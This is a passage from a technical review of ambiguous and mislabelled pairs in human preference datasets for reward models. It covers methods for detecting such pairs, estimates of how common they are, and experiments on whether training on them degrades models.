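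An ensemble of ten costs about ten times as much to train as one reward model, mainly to average out accidents of training order.

### How the loss changes during training

A cheaper approach records what happens to each pair while a single reward model trains. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, do this as groundwork for Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), their method for learning from unreliable labels. They train a reward model for T epochs, or passes through the data, and compute three numbers for each pair:

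- mean loss = the average of the pair's loss over the T epochs
- loss variance = the average squared distance of those losses from their mean
- accuracy = the fraction of epochs in which the chosen response scores higher.

The half of the dataset with the lowest mean loss is "robust", and the half with the highest is "non-robust". The "ambiguous" group is the half with the highest loss variance. Since the first two groups cover the whole dataset, every ambiguous pair is also either robust or non-robust.

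Four invented pairs show what these numbers respond to.

| Margins over four epochs | Mean loss | Loss variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +3, +3, +4 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 100% |
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.69 | 0.003 | 50% |
| +2, −2, +2, −2 | 1.13 | 1.0 | 50% |
| −2.2, −2, −2, −1.8 | 2.13 | 0.015 | 0% |

The pair in the second row is a near-tie, and the model consistently scores its two responses as nearly equal. Its loss barely changes, so CRM would be unlikely to classify it as ambiguous. The pair in the third row has the same accuracy, but the model's preference flips every epoch and the loss variance is 400 times as large. CRM's measure picks out pairs like this. A near-tie can still end up in the ambiguous group if the model gradually memorizes its arbitrary label, because its loss then falls from epoch to epoch.

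Loss variance also tends to be higher for pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, because the loss curve is steep when the margin is negative and almost flat when it is large and positive. A margin that alternates between 2.5 and 3.5 gives a loss variance of about 0.0006, while one that alternates between −2.5 and −3.5 gives about 0.23, more than 300 times as much. The ambiguous half is therefore likely to include many wrong labels.

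The researchers report that in a number of the ambiguous pairs they read, people would struggle to tell the two responses apart. In one, the user asks how to make good pizza at home. Both responses give long and fairly sensible advice, though the chosen one opens by congratulating the user on an engagement the user never mentioned. Examples from the non-robust group look more like errors. In one, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the chosen response offers suggestions while the rejected one refuses.

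Recording losses takes almost no extra computation if the model is training anyway, but their variance isn't very informative without several epochs, and the reward models in the main experiments train for only two. A more serious problem is that the model learns from the same labels its losses are used to check. If those losses also determine its training data, it will tend to be trained on pairs that agree with its mistakes, which is known as confirmation bias. To address this, CRM trains two reward models side by side and uses each model's losses to select low-loss pairs for the other.

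Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested how well high loss identifies wrong labels by deliberately swapping 40% of the labels. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had swapped labels under CRM and 78% under ordinary training, compared with 40% for a random selection. This is strong evidence that the measures can find mislabelled pairs, but it doesn't test whether they can find ambiguous ones, because swapping labels at random creates no new ambiguity.

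### Votes from outside reward models

Yeh and colleagues avoid some of the confirmation problem by using reward models that other developers trained. Their eight models were among the highest-scoring on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. They sort pairs into four groups by v, the number of models that agree with the recorded label: no agreement (v = 0), low agreement (1 to 3), high agreement (4 to 7) and full agreement (8). The name "high agreement" is misleading for some pairs, because the group includes those on which the models split 4–4.

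The researchers prefer outside models because models trained on HH-RLHF could learn its errors. The method requires no new training, only eight scoring passes through the data. The share of pairs on which new human annotators preferred the originally chosen response rose steadily from the no-agreement group to the full-agreement group.

Counting votes ignores the size of each margin, so a near-tie can still get a unanimous vote. If all eight models gave one reply about the running routine a lead of 0.01, the pair would get the same count as the request for Demi Lovato's address. The models also have to rank pairs in which both responses are equally bad, which Yeh and colleagues believe explains why the models disagreed more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. And the votes aren't independent if developers trained the models on similar data.

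### Do the measures find the same pairs?

Different measures of uncertainty often disagree about a pair, even when all of them are margins. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the size, ignoring sign, of two margins: the margin from an outside reward model and the policy's implicit margin, which is the difference between the two scores implied by DPO. Some researchers select pairs with a large outside margin because the preference is clear. Others select pairs with a small implicit margin because the policy still has something to learn from them. The two rules conflict when both margins are large, in which case only the first rule keeps the pair, and when both are small, in which case only the second does.

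These rules conflict because a small margin means something different in each. Every pair has an implicit margin of zero before DPO training starts, so a small implicit margin may only mean that the policy hasn't learned the pair yet. Huang and colleagues combine the two margins by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the outside margin. This gives a high value to pairs that the reward model separates clearly and the policy does not.

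Ignoring the sign can also hide a direct contradiction between the two models. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model puts an incorrect answer ahead by 6.2, while the policy puts the correct answer ahead by 5.5. Both margins are large, so the pair isn't ambiguous by either model's scores. The combined measure gives this pair 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. If the researchers had kept the signs, it would have scored 11.7 and looked like an excellent pair for training.

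Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found only a weak correlation between outside and implicit margins across UltraFeedback. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative outside margins. Implicit margins from two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, correlated strongly. This suggests that the way a margin is computed can matter more than the size of the model, and that agreement between two similar models is weak evidence that either is right. Pairs with especially large margins under one outside reward model also sometimes looked ambiguous under another with a similar ranking on RewardBench.

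Deng and colleagues respond by converting each margin into a rough probability that the label is correct, and then combining the probabilities. For two sources with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the result is

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

Two sources at 0.9 combine to 0.99. One at 0.9 and one at 0.1 combine to 0.5, as do two at 0.5, so the combined number can be the same whether two models confidently contradict each other or are both undecided. The formula also assumes that the sources make independent errors given the true preference, which isn't very plausible for models with similar training data.

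A more serious problem is that model margins don't match human disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small margin can identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagree, using 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that also predict a spread for each response did better, scoring up to 0.65.

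Margins were, however, smaller on ties. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the favored response an average probability of 66%, compared with 79% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. A small margin is therefore some evidence of a near-tie but almost no evidence of a split among annotators. The necklace pair suggests why a split can occur with a large margin. Its two responses are very different, and a reward model that has learned to favor detail in general could score the long one much higher even though annotators are divided.

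Research on image recognition supports the same conclusion. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares the uncertainty of image classifiers with human disagreement on two sets of images that many people had labelled. Disagreement among eight models had a correlation of only 0.315 with disagreement among people. All eight models agreed on 83.5% of the images, and those images ranged from ones people found obvious to ones they strongly disagreed about. Measures based on a single model had correlations between 0.24 and 0.55. Classifying images isn't the same as comparing chat responses, but Yeh and colleagues' committee also has eight members, and these results are a reason not to treat its unanimous votes as proof that people would agree.

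### What a single label can't reveal

Better models won't fully solve this problem if each pair has only one label. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) use coins to explain why in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A model may predict heads with 50% probability because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish a coin that favors heads from one that favors tails. Its predictions are right on average in both cases, but it has something left to learn only in the second.

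The same argument applies to preferences. Suppose a reward model can't tell 1,000 pairs apart. In the first case, people are evenly divided on every pair. In the second, everyone prefers A on 500 pairs and B on the other 500. If each pair gets one label, both cases produce about 500 labels for A and 500 for B, with no pattern the model can detect, so its best prediction is a 50% chance of A for every pair. The uncertainty comes entirely from human disagreement in the first case and entirely from the model's inability to tell the pairs apart in the second.

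A second label from a different, randomly chosen annotator separates them:

| | Case one: people are divided | Case two: the model is ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single labels that favor A | 50% | 50% |
| How often two annotators' labels match | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that both favor A | 25% | 50% |
| Covariance: chance that both favor A, minus 0.5² | 0 | 0.25 |

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for numerical outcomes. If a model's predictions are right on average, the covariance it predicts between two independent answers equals the part of the uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The paper also proves that using the same answer twice doesn't work. The covariance then equals the total uncertainty, which is 0.25 in both cases in this example, and the two parts can't be separated without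 further assumptions about the data.

Ensemble methods treat disagreement between models as a sign that the models haven't learned enough, which works only if such models make different predictions. Johnson and colleagues trained an ensemble on a large artificial dataset with a pattern that its members were unable to fit. The models all made nearly the same wrong predictions, so the measured uncertainty was low. The same could happen with ten reward models if they all failed to learn the same subtle reason for preferring one response.

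To use the second label, Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict both answers and let it see the first one before it predicts the second. If seeing the first answer changes the prediction, the model didn't already know how likely each answer was. For answer A, the estimate of its ignorance is

P(A) × [P(A after seeing A) − P(A)].

In case one, the first label gives no information about the second, so the estimate is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. In case two, the first label fully determines the second, so the estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. In the researchers' tests, the method gave accurate estimates on real images with several human labels and also worked on artificial language tasks.

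For preference data, the two labels have to come from different people. Suppose half of all annotators firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B. If the same person labels the pair twice, the labels will always match, and the calculation will count the division of opinion as a fact that the model failed to learn. Even labels from two different people can't distinguish a near-tie from a firm disagreement.

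Developers may need two labels per item only in a separate calibration set, rather than in the whole dataset. For questions with two possible answers, Johnson and colleagues show that such a set is enough to bound the true probabilities, even if the model's own predictions are badly calibrated.

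## What share of preference datasets do ambiguous pairs make up?

Reported shares range from about 10% to more than half of a dataset, mostly because researchers count different things. Some count pairs on which people disagree, some count probable labelling errors, and others count pairs whose two responses have scores closer than some cut-off. For chat data labelled by people, a defensible estimate is that 20% to 40% of all pairs are ambiguous, and that in 10% to 15% of all pairs, some annotators strongly prefer one response while others strongly prefer the other.

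### The reported figures

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 appears several times in the table below because two teams counted it differently. Zhang and colleagues used all the ratings for about 12,000 pairs, including pairs that Nvidia had left out of its public release because annotators disagreed too much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a second set of labels, from annotators who compared the two responses directly.

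For *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students judged pairs that included images, video and audio as well as text. The tie rates come from two websites where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes almost 1.8 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a much smaller site that ran for four days, online and at a conference on language models.

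| Dataset | Size | Judges | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 pairs | 4 people per pair | Opposite preferences, at least one of them more than slight | 39% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 10,000 pairs | 4 people per pair | Significant preferences in both directions | 11% | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 pairs | 3–5 people per pair | Opposite preferences, at least one of them more than slight | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |
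| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 pairs | 3–5 people per pair | Significant preferences in both directions | 15% | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, direct comparisons | about 9,100 pairs, after filtering | 3–5 people per pair | Average preference rounds to zero | 22% | Wang, Bukharin and colleagues |
| Omni-Reward benchmark | 3,725 pairs kept | 3 people per pair | Conflicting preferences | 15% | Jin and colleagues |
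| Chatbot Arena | 1.8 million votes | 1 visitor per comparison | Tie | 18.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | 1.8 million votes | 1 visitor per comparison | "Both are bad" | 17.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| RSI Arena | 1,291 votes | 1 visitor per comparison | Tie | 12.3% | *RSI Arena* |
| RSI Arena | 1,291 votes | 1 visitor per comparison | "Both are bad" | 10.0% | *RSI Arena* |
| HH-RLHF | about 161,000 pairs | 10 reward models trained on it | Negative mean margin | about 25% | Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
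| HH-RLHF | about 161,000 pairs | 10 reward models trained on it | Mean margin between the 20th and 40th percentiles | 20%, by construction | Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | about 161,000 pairs | 8 outside reward models | At most 3 models agree with the label | 26% | Yeh and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 pairs | AI ratings | Rating gap below 1.0 | about 50% | Pang and colleagues |
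| UltraFeedback | 61,000 pairs | AI ratings | Rating gap below 0.5 | 12% (7,387 pairs) | Pang and colleagues |

### Why an average would be meaningless

Zhang and colleagues' figures of 39% and 24% exclude pairs that every annotator called a tie and pairs on which annotators disagreed only slightly. The Chatbot Arena tie rate of 18.7% includes near-ties that the visitor recognized, but because each comparison gets only one vote, it misses pairs on which another visitor would have picked the other answer. Averaging 39% and 18.7% would combine two largely separate groups of pairs.

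The 15% from Omni-Reward comes from a different rule. Jin and colleagues first discarded 23% of the items because the written criterion for judging them was invalid, and then another 15% because the three annotators' preferences conflicted. Annotators could label a pair a tie, so near-ties stayed in if all three labeled them that way. They also judged each pair by a stated criterion, which should have prevented many disagreements about what "better" means.

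Even with identical rules, the share of pairs counted as ambiguous depends on the number of annotators. Suppose that on every pair in a dataset, 90% of people would prefer response A. Two annotators would disagree on 18% of pairs, three would fail to be unanimous on 27%, four on 34% and five on 41%. MultiPref used four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 used three to five, so this could explain some of the difference between their figures. Zhang and colleagues report that over 30% of examples across the two datasets have diverging preferences. This average is the easiest one here to justify because one team applied nearly the same rule to both datasets, but it still depends on how many people judged each pair.

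The HH-RLHF figures come from models, and two of them overlap. About 25% of pairs have a negative mean margin, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues treat as a sign that the label may be wrong. To find the ambiguous pairs, they sorted the data by mean margin, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the third or fourth tenth did about as well as guessing, so the researchers called those two tenths, or 20% of the data, ambiguous. A finer division could have moved either edge of this band. Margins turn positive at around the 25th percentile, so roughly the lowest quarter of the band also has negative margins, and adding the two figures would count those pairs twice.

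Yeh and colleagues report that "over 25%" of HH-RLHF has little or no support from their eight reward models. This combines the 7.1% of pairs where no model agrees with the label and the 18.7% where one to three do. The share would be 7.1% if only pairs with no support were counted, and 63% if every pair without unanimous support were. At most three models agree with the label on 39% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 21% of the helpfulness pairs. The 7.1% is a poor count of ambiguous pairs, because mislabelling was the main problem in the cases the researchers examined from that group.

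Raising the rating-gap cut-off from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the share of UltraFeedback pairs counted as ambiguous from 12% to about 50%. Pang and colleagues found that about half the pairs in a smaller dataset of 7,000, also rated by AI, had a gap below 1.0. They chose 0.5 as the default for deciding how to train on a pair, not as an estimate of when people can no longer tell two responses apart, and they also tested other values.

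"Near-tie" can also refer to models instead of responses. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calls a comparison between two models a near-tie if neither wins more than about 60% of the votes that name a winner. By this measure, 17.6% of the well-sampled model pairs on Chatbot Arena are near-ties, as are 14.2% of comparisons in an image dataset and 41% in a dataset of computer code. These figures don't measure how many preference pairs are ambiguous, because two models can each win half the time even if every vote is easy, for instance if one is better at poetry and the other at arithmetic. Lee treats the cut-off as variable, which is sensible for any of the thresholds above.

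### How the share moves within HelpSteer2

The direct comparisons in HelpSteer2 show how much the criterion for ambiguity matters when the pairs and the annotators stay the same. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or answered that neither response was valid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left zero, which would have meant a tie, off the scale so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

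For each pair, the researchers kept the three labels closest to one another. If even those three were more than two steps apart, they removed the pair, which happened to 10% of them. For the rest, they averaged the three labels and rounded to the nearest whole number. The same annotators had also rated each response's helpfulness separately. The published percentages give at least five possible shares of ambiguous pairs among those that survived the first filter:

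| Criterion | Share of remaining pairs |
|---|---|
| Equal helpfulness ratings and an average preference of zero | 15% |
| Average preference of zero | 22% |
| Equal helpfulness ratings | 27% |
| Equal ratings, or an average preference of zero, or both | 34% |
| Average preference no stronger than "slightly better" | 55% |

Even the two most natural criteria for ambiguity, equal ratings and no average preference, disagree about many pairs. When two responses had equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale is often too coarse to show a difference that people notice when comparing responses side by side.

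The 22% are pairs whose average label rounds to zero, although no annotator could call a tie. Because the three labels for a pair are at most two steps apart, this happens only when all three annotators chose "slightly better" but split 2–1 on which response was better, as in −1, −1 and 1. A majority vote would have given each of these pairs a winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues excluded them from training because such weak evidence of a preference might add noise, which left 7,118 pairs.

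None of these 2–1 splits would count as diverging under Zhang and colleagues' rule, applied to the same three labels, because every preference is slight. Their 24% and the 22% from direct comparisons therefore come from the same dataset but cover mostly different pairs.

The first step of the procedure also hides some strong disagreements. Suppose four annotators answer 2, 2, 3 and −3. The procedure drops the −3 as an outlier and records a clear win for the second response, although one annotator thought the first was much better. Zhang and colleagues would count this pair as having significant preferences in both directions.

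### What filtering hides in newer data

Published data can overstate how much annotators agreed, as a later Nvidia dataset shows. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs, each labeled by three to five annotators. The researchers removed every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response, then applied the same filter for labels more than two steps apart. They kept pairs with an average label of zero in the public dataset but didn't use them to train reward models.

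A high kappa on filtered data is largely a result of the filtering. The published pairs have a weighted kappa of 0.89, which suggests excellent agreement. In HelpSteer2's direct comparisons, kappa was only 0.489 for the raw labels, but it rose to 0.843 after the researchers dropped outlying labels and the most divided pairs, and to 0.878 after they also dropped the pairs with an average of zero.

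The share of near-ties also varies widely within HelpSteer3, although one research team collected all the ratings on the same scale. In the general, science and code subsets, the most common verdicts are around "better" for one response or the other. In the multilingual subset, the most common average is around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest this could be because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, or because the multilingual prompts, which came from older ChatGPT conversations, were easier. Neither explanation works well alone. HelpSteer2's averages also peak around zero, even though its annotators came from the same company as those for the other three subsets. The code prompts came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the multilingual ones, but their verdicts are decisive.

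MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include individual votes, so other researchers can apply their own rules. Fang and colleagues turn these votes into soft labels, counting a tie as half a vote for each response, and report that a "substantial fraction" of pairs get split votes. They then discard every pair that comes out exactly even, such as one with votes of A, A, B and B or A, tie, tie and B. Any measure of ambiguity based on their processed data would therefore miss the most evenly divided pairs.

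### Where "20–40% noise" comes from

Many papers on cleaning preference data begin by claiming that 20% to 40% of pairs are noisy, often citing *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). In that paper, a noisy preference is one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. The 20% to 40% figure is therefore an error rate, and it assumes that every pair has a right answer.

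Their evidence is a table of ten noise rates from earlier work, ranging from 15% to about 41%. Only one of the ten is for human judges, 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The others are for AI judges and reward models. If a reward model disagrees with 35% of the human choices in a test set, that doesn't mean 35% of the human labels are bad, because the model may be wrong in most of those cases.

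Later papers have sometimes made the claim stronger. Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, among others, for the statement that 20% to 40% of pairs in open-source datasets "may be corrupted". They also say that roughly 20% to 30% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy, citing work that found negative mean margins on about 25% of the dataset's pairs.

An error rate alone doesn't determine the share of ambiguous pairs. Suppose crowdworkers contradict an expert on 30% of pairs. It could be that no pairs are ambiguous and 30% of the crowdworkers' labels are mistakes. It could also be that they make no mistakes but 60% of pairs are ambiguous and get random labels, which contradict the expert half the time. Or 40% of pairs could be ambiguous and labeled at random, with mistakes on one in six of the rest.

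Agreement rates, like the rate at which people change their own choices, don't show what share of pairs are ambiguous. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6% among labellers at OpenAI. Either figure could come from a mix of pairs that split labellers evenly and pairs with an obvious winner, or from moderately divided opinion on every pair.

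### Do better models produce more near-ties?

Near-ties became more common as Meta developed Llama 2, a family of open models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, switching to improved versions of the model to write the responses as those versions became available. The share of pairs marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically, while the share with strong preferences fell. The paper attributes this to annotators finding it hard to choose between two equally good responses.

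This is plausible, but over the same period Meta also hired more annotators, the annotators became more experienced, and the company deliberately collected longer conversations. Any of these changes could have affected how often annotators felt unsure.

Chen and colleagues looked at Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same for months, which helps to separate changes in the judges from changes in the models. They found no trend in ties, with an estimated change of −0.09 percentage points a month and a standard error of 0.22. People don't seem to have become more willing to call ties as they gained experience with chatbots. If the same was true of Meta's annotators, the increase in near-ties probably came from the responses or the prompts. The Arena result doesn't show how better models affect the tie rate, because the models in each pair never improved.

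The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs of models that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to visitors' rising standards, after checking whether prompts, changes to the website or changes in how companies ran the models could explain it. As standards rise, a developer who makes annotators pick a winner would collect more choices between two unacceptable responses, even with the same models.

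Tie rates seem to depend more on the gap between the two models than on how good they are. Lee calculated the tie rate for each pair of models on Chatbot Arena and found a median of 11.4%, compared with 21.1% for closely matched models. The overall tie rate on such a site therefore depends on which models it pairs. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site deliberately concentrated votes on models of similar strength.

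The newer RSI Arena doesn't show a general rise in ties. Its tie rate was 12.3%, lower than Chatbot Arena's 18.7%, even though it also began to favor close matches on the third day. But its voters and models were different, and it counts a vote only if the visitor had time to read both answers, which may have removed some careless ties. With only 159 ties, it is weak evidence for or against a general rise.

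Developers who sample both responses from the same model, as Meta did, can therefore expect more near-ties as that model improves. They can avoid many of them by pairing responses that differ more. For example, the OLMo 3 pairs that match a large model's response with a much smaller model's should contain fewer near-ties than pairs sampled only from the large model, however good the large model becomes.

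### A range for human-labelled data

HelpSteer2's direct comparisons give the most complete count of ambiguous pairs because they cover both strong disagreements and near-ties. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed 10% of pairs because annotators disagreed widely, and 22% of the remaining pairs had an average preference of zero. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of the original pairs.

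MultiPref's figure is higher, at 39%, even though it excludes ties and mild disagreements, but each pair had four annotators, and one dissenter can be enough for a pair to count. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students gave different verdicts on 41% of HH-RLHF pairs, including cases where only one of them had a preference. At the low end, visitors to Chatbot Arena called a tie on about 19% of comparisons, a figure that doesn't include pairs on which people would disagree. Most of these results fall between 20% and 40%, though counting every disagreement, however slight, could give a higher figure.

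The estimate of 10% to 15% for strong disagreement rests mainly on MultiPref (11%) and HelpSteer2 (15%). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed a similar share, 10%, although their rule also removes some milder disagreements. Both ranges apply to general chat data before filtering. They could be far too high for a dataset whose makers kept only pairs with a large quality gap, and too low for one that pairs two responses from the same strong model.

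The wider range happens to match the "20–40% noise" figure, but that figure includes plain labelling mistakes and excludes ambiguous pairs that an expert would have labelled the same way.

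## Do models trained on ambiguous pairs turn out worse?

Models trained only on ambiguous pairs turn out worse than models trained only on clear ones. Several teams have found this with different data and methods. When researchers mix ambiguous pairs into clear data, the harm is much smaller, and on some measures the model even improves.

### Training on ambiguous pairs alone

Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by mean margin, split it into ten equal groups of about 16,000 pairs, and trained a reward model from scratch on each. They then measured how often each model agreed with the labels in the validation set.

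| Position in the ranking by mean margin | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below 50% |
| 20% to 40% | About 50% |
| 40% to 90% | Clearly above 50% |
| Highest 10% | Above 50%, but not the best |

Size can't explain these differences, because every group has the same number of pairs. The clearest pairs aren't necessarily the best ones to learn from. On the highest tenth, training loss fell quickly towards zero while validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was picking up surface patterns.

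The low scores are less surprising given how the researchers formed the groups. A pair falls in the lowest group because its label contradicts what ten models learned from the whole dataset. The validation set comes from the same source, so a model trained only on contradicting labels is almost bound to do badly on it. A pair falls near zero because the ten models detected nothing in it that predicts the label, so a model trained on 16,000 such pairs can learn little that carries over to other pairs.

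Pang and colleagues avoided this circularity by sorting pairs by ratings that existed before any training. They divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the two responses' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each part, and tuned the open model LLaMA-3-8B on each sample with DPO. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Performance fell as the rating gaps in the training pairs narrowed. On the narrowest gaps, training was also slower and the model's implicit margins stayed smaller.

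Zhang, Jing and colleagues extended the comparison from reward models to the policies tuned with them. They trained one reward model on the robust half of HH-RLHF (lowest average loss), one on the non-robust half (highest average loss), one on the ambiguous half (highest loss variance) and one on the full dataset. They then used each reward model to train a policy with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 judged the policy's responses.

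| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% / 37.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 18.0% / 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 43.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 39.0% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% / 49.7% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 46.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% / 27.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 58.7% / 18.0% |

On helpfulness, the policy trained on the ambiguous half loses to the opponent far more often than it wins, while the policy trained on the full dataset wins more often than it loses. On harmlessness, the policy trained on the ambiguous half wins slightly more often than it loses, though it gains much less than the policies trained on the other groups.

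The researchers don't name the opponent alongside these results. In their general description of the evaluation, they write that GPT-4 compares each policy's responses with the "SFT targets". SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, so the phrase most naturally means the reference answers from that stage, though it could also mean responses from the fine-tuned model that every policy started from. A 47.4% loss rate against the starting model would mean that tuning with the ambiguous half made the policy less helpful. The same rate against reference answers wouldn't show this, because the starting model might have lost just as often.

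It is also odd that the ambiguous half did worse than the non-robust half, which should contain most of the wrong labels. This is probably because selecting by loss variance tends to catch many wrong labels and miss near-ties whose loss stays steady. These results therefore provide little evidence about near-ties, and they don't separate the effect of ambiguous pairs from that of mislabelled ones.

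A random half of the dataset would have been a fairer comparison than the full set, which is twice as large. The researchers don't report how many responses GPT-4 judged, but the percentages are consistent with 300 comparisons. With that many, the gap in helpfulness between the ambiguous half and the full dataset is too large to be chance, and the gap in harmlessness probably is too. But the researchers seem to have trained only one policy per group, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs.

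### Uninformative or harmful?

Pairs are uninformative if adding them to a good dataset leaves the model about as good as before, and harmful if adding them makes it worse. If a model trained only on one group of pairs has chance accuracy, that group could be either uninformative or harmful.

Suppose a developer labels 2,000 pairs by coin toss. A reward model trained on them alone would be right about half the time. If the developer adds them to 100,000 well-labelled pairs, the random labels might roughly cancel out, or the model might memorize them and get slightly worse at everything else. The 50% score doesn't help predict which will happen. A group of pairs can also score 50% without containing any ambiguous ones, for instance if half of its labels are right and half are wrong.

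A model whose accuracy is below chance, say 40%, has systematically learned to prefer the responses that the validation labels mark as worse. In a mixture, the pairs that taught it this would counteract what the model learns from the rest. There is also direct evidence that wrong labels do harm. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels at random, the resulting policy's win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% without the swaps. The evidence that mislabelled pairs do damage is therefore much stronger than any evidence from the ten-group experiment that ambiguous pairs do.

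One way to look for harm without a mixture is to ask whether ambiguous pairs leave a model worse than no preference training at all. Pang and colleagues ran an experiment that allows this comparison, although they were interested in something else, namely whether it matters if both responses in a pair are good or both are bad. They took 2,000 pairs with two equally high ratings and 2,000 with two equally low ones, and tuned two models on each set with DPO. Since the ratings were identical, the choice of winner was arbitrary as far as the ratings go. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the rates after adjustment for length in brackets:

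| Training data | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.2% (3.7%) | 1.2% (2.4%) |
| 2,000 ties, both responses good | 6.3% (2.7%) | 2.4% (4.2%) |
| 2,000 ties, both responses bad | 7.6% (2.9%) | 1.9% (3.3%) |
| Full UltraFeedback | 16.8% (9.4%) | 4.7% (5.1%) |

After training on tied pairs, LLaMA got worse and Mistral got slightly better. LLaMA's drop of 3 to 4 points is probably real, since its starting score had a standard error of about 1. Mistral's gain is smaller, but so is its standard error, and the gain appears in both columns of numbers. If tied pairs were inherently harmful, they should have hurt both models, so the effect may depend on the model or the training settings.

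In Zhang, Jing and colleagues' results, adding the non-robust half of the dataset to the robust half cut the helpfulness lead (wins minus losses) from 19 points to 7 and the harmlessness lead from 47 to 20. Something in the non-robust half clearly does damage when mixed with good data. But that half contains mislabelled pairs, ambiguous pairs and pairs that are merely difficult, and wrong labels could account for the whole effect.

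### Disagreeing with an arbitrary label

Some researchers instead look for damage in the reward model's mistakes on its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one from before training on HH-RLHF and one from after. The earlier model scored the chosen response higher in 57% of the dataset's pairs, and the later model did so in 74%. In the other 26%, the later model scored the rejected response higher. These include pairs that the earlier model had ranked in line with the label, which make up 8% of the dataset.

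To find out why reward models sometimes contradict human labels, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. On 73% of pairs, it marked both responses the same for those two features, so its marks favored neither response. Where they did favor one, they matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked in line with the label, but on only 34% of those that both ranked against it. Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model was more likely to contradict the label when the two responses were similar overall. They conclude that the reward model's failures often come from ambiguous entries in the dataset.

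The study doesn't show that ambiguous pairs made the reward model worse, because it didn't compare models trained with more or fewer of them. Even a perfect reward model would disagree with many labels. Suppose 40% of a dataset's pairs are near-ties with arbitrary labels, and all the other labels are right. A model that ranks every clear pair correctly would still disagree with the label on half of the near-ties, which is 20% of the dataset. Much of the 26% could be harmless disagreement of this kind.

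The 34% figure points to another cause. If the pairs that both reward models got "wrong" were all near-ties, GPT-4 Turbo should have agreed with about half of the labels whenever it expressed a preference. It contradicted about two thirds of them, so some of these pairs are probably mislabelled. This fits the negative mean margins that Wang and colleagues found on a similar share of the dataset. Revel and colleagues caution that the pattern for similar responses could reflect either noisy human choices or a reward model too inaccurate to tell them apart.

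### Adding near-ties to clear pairs

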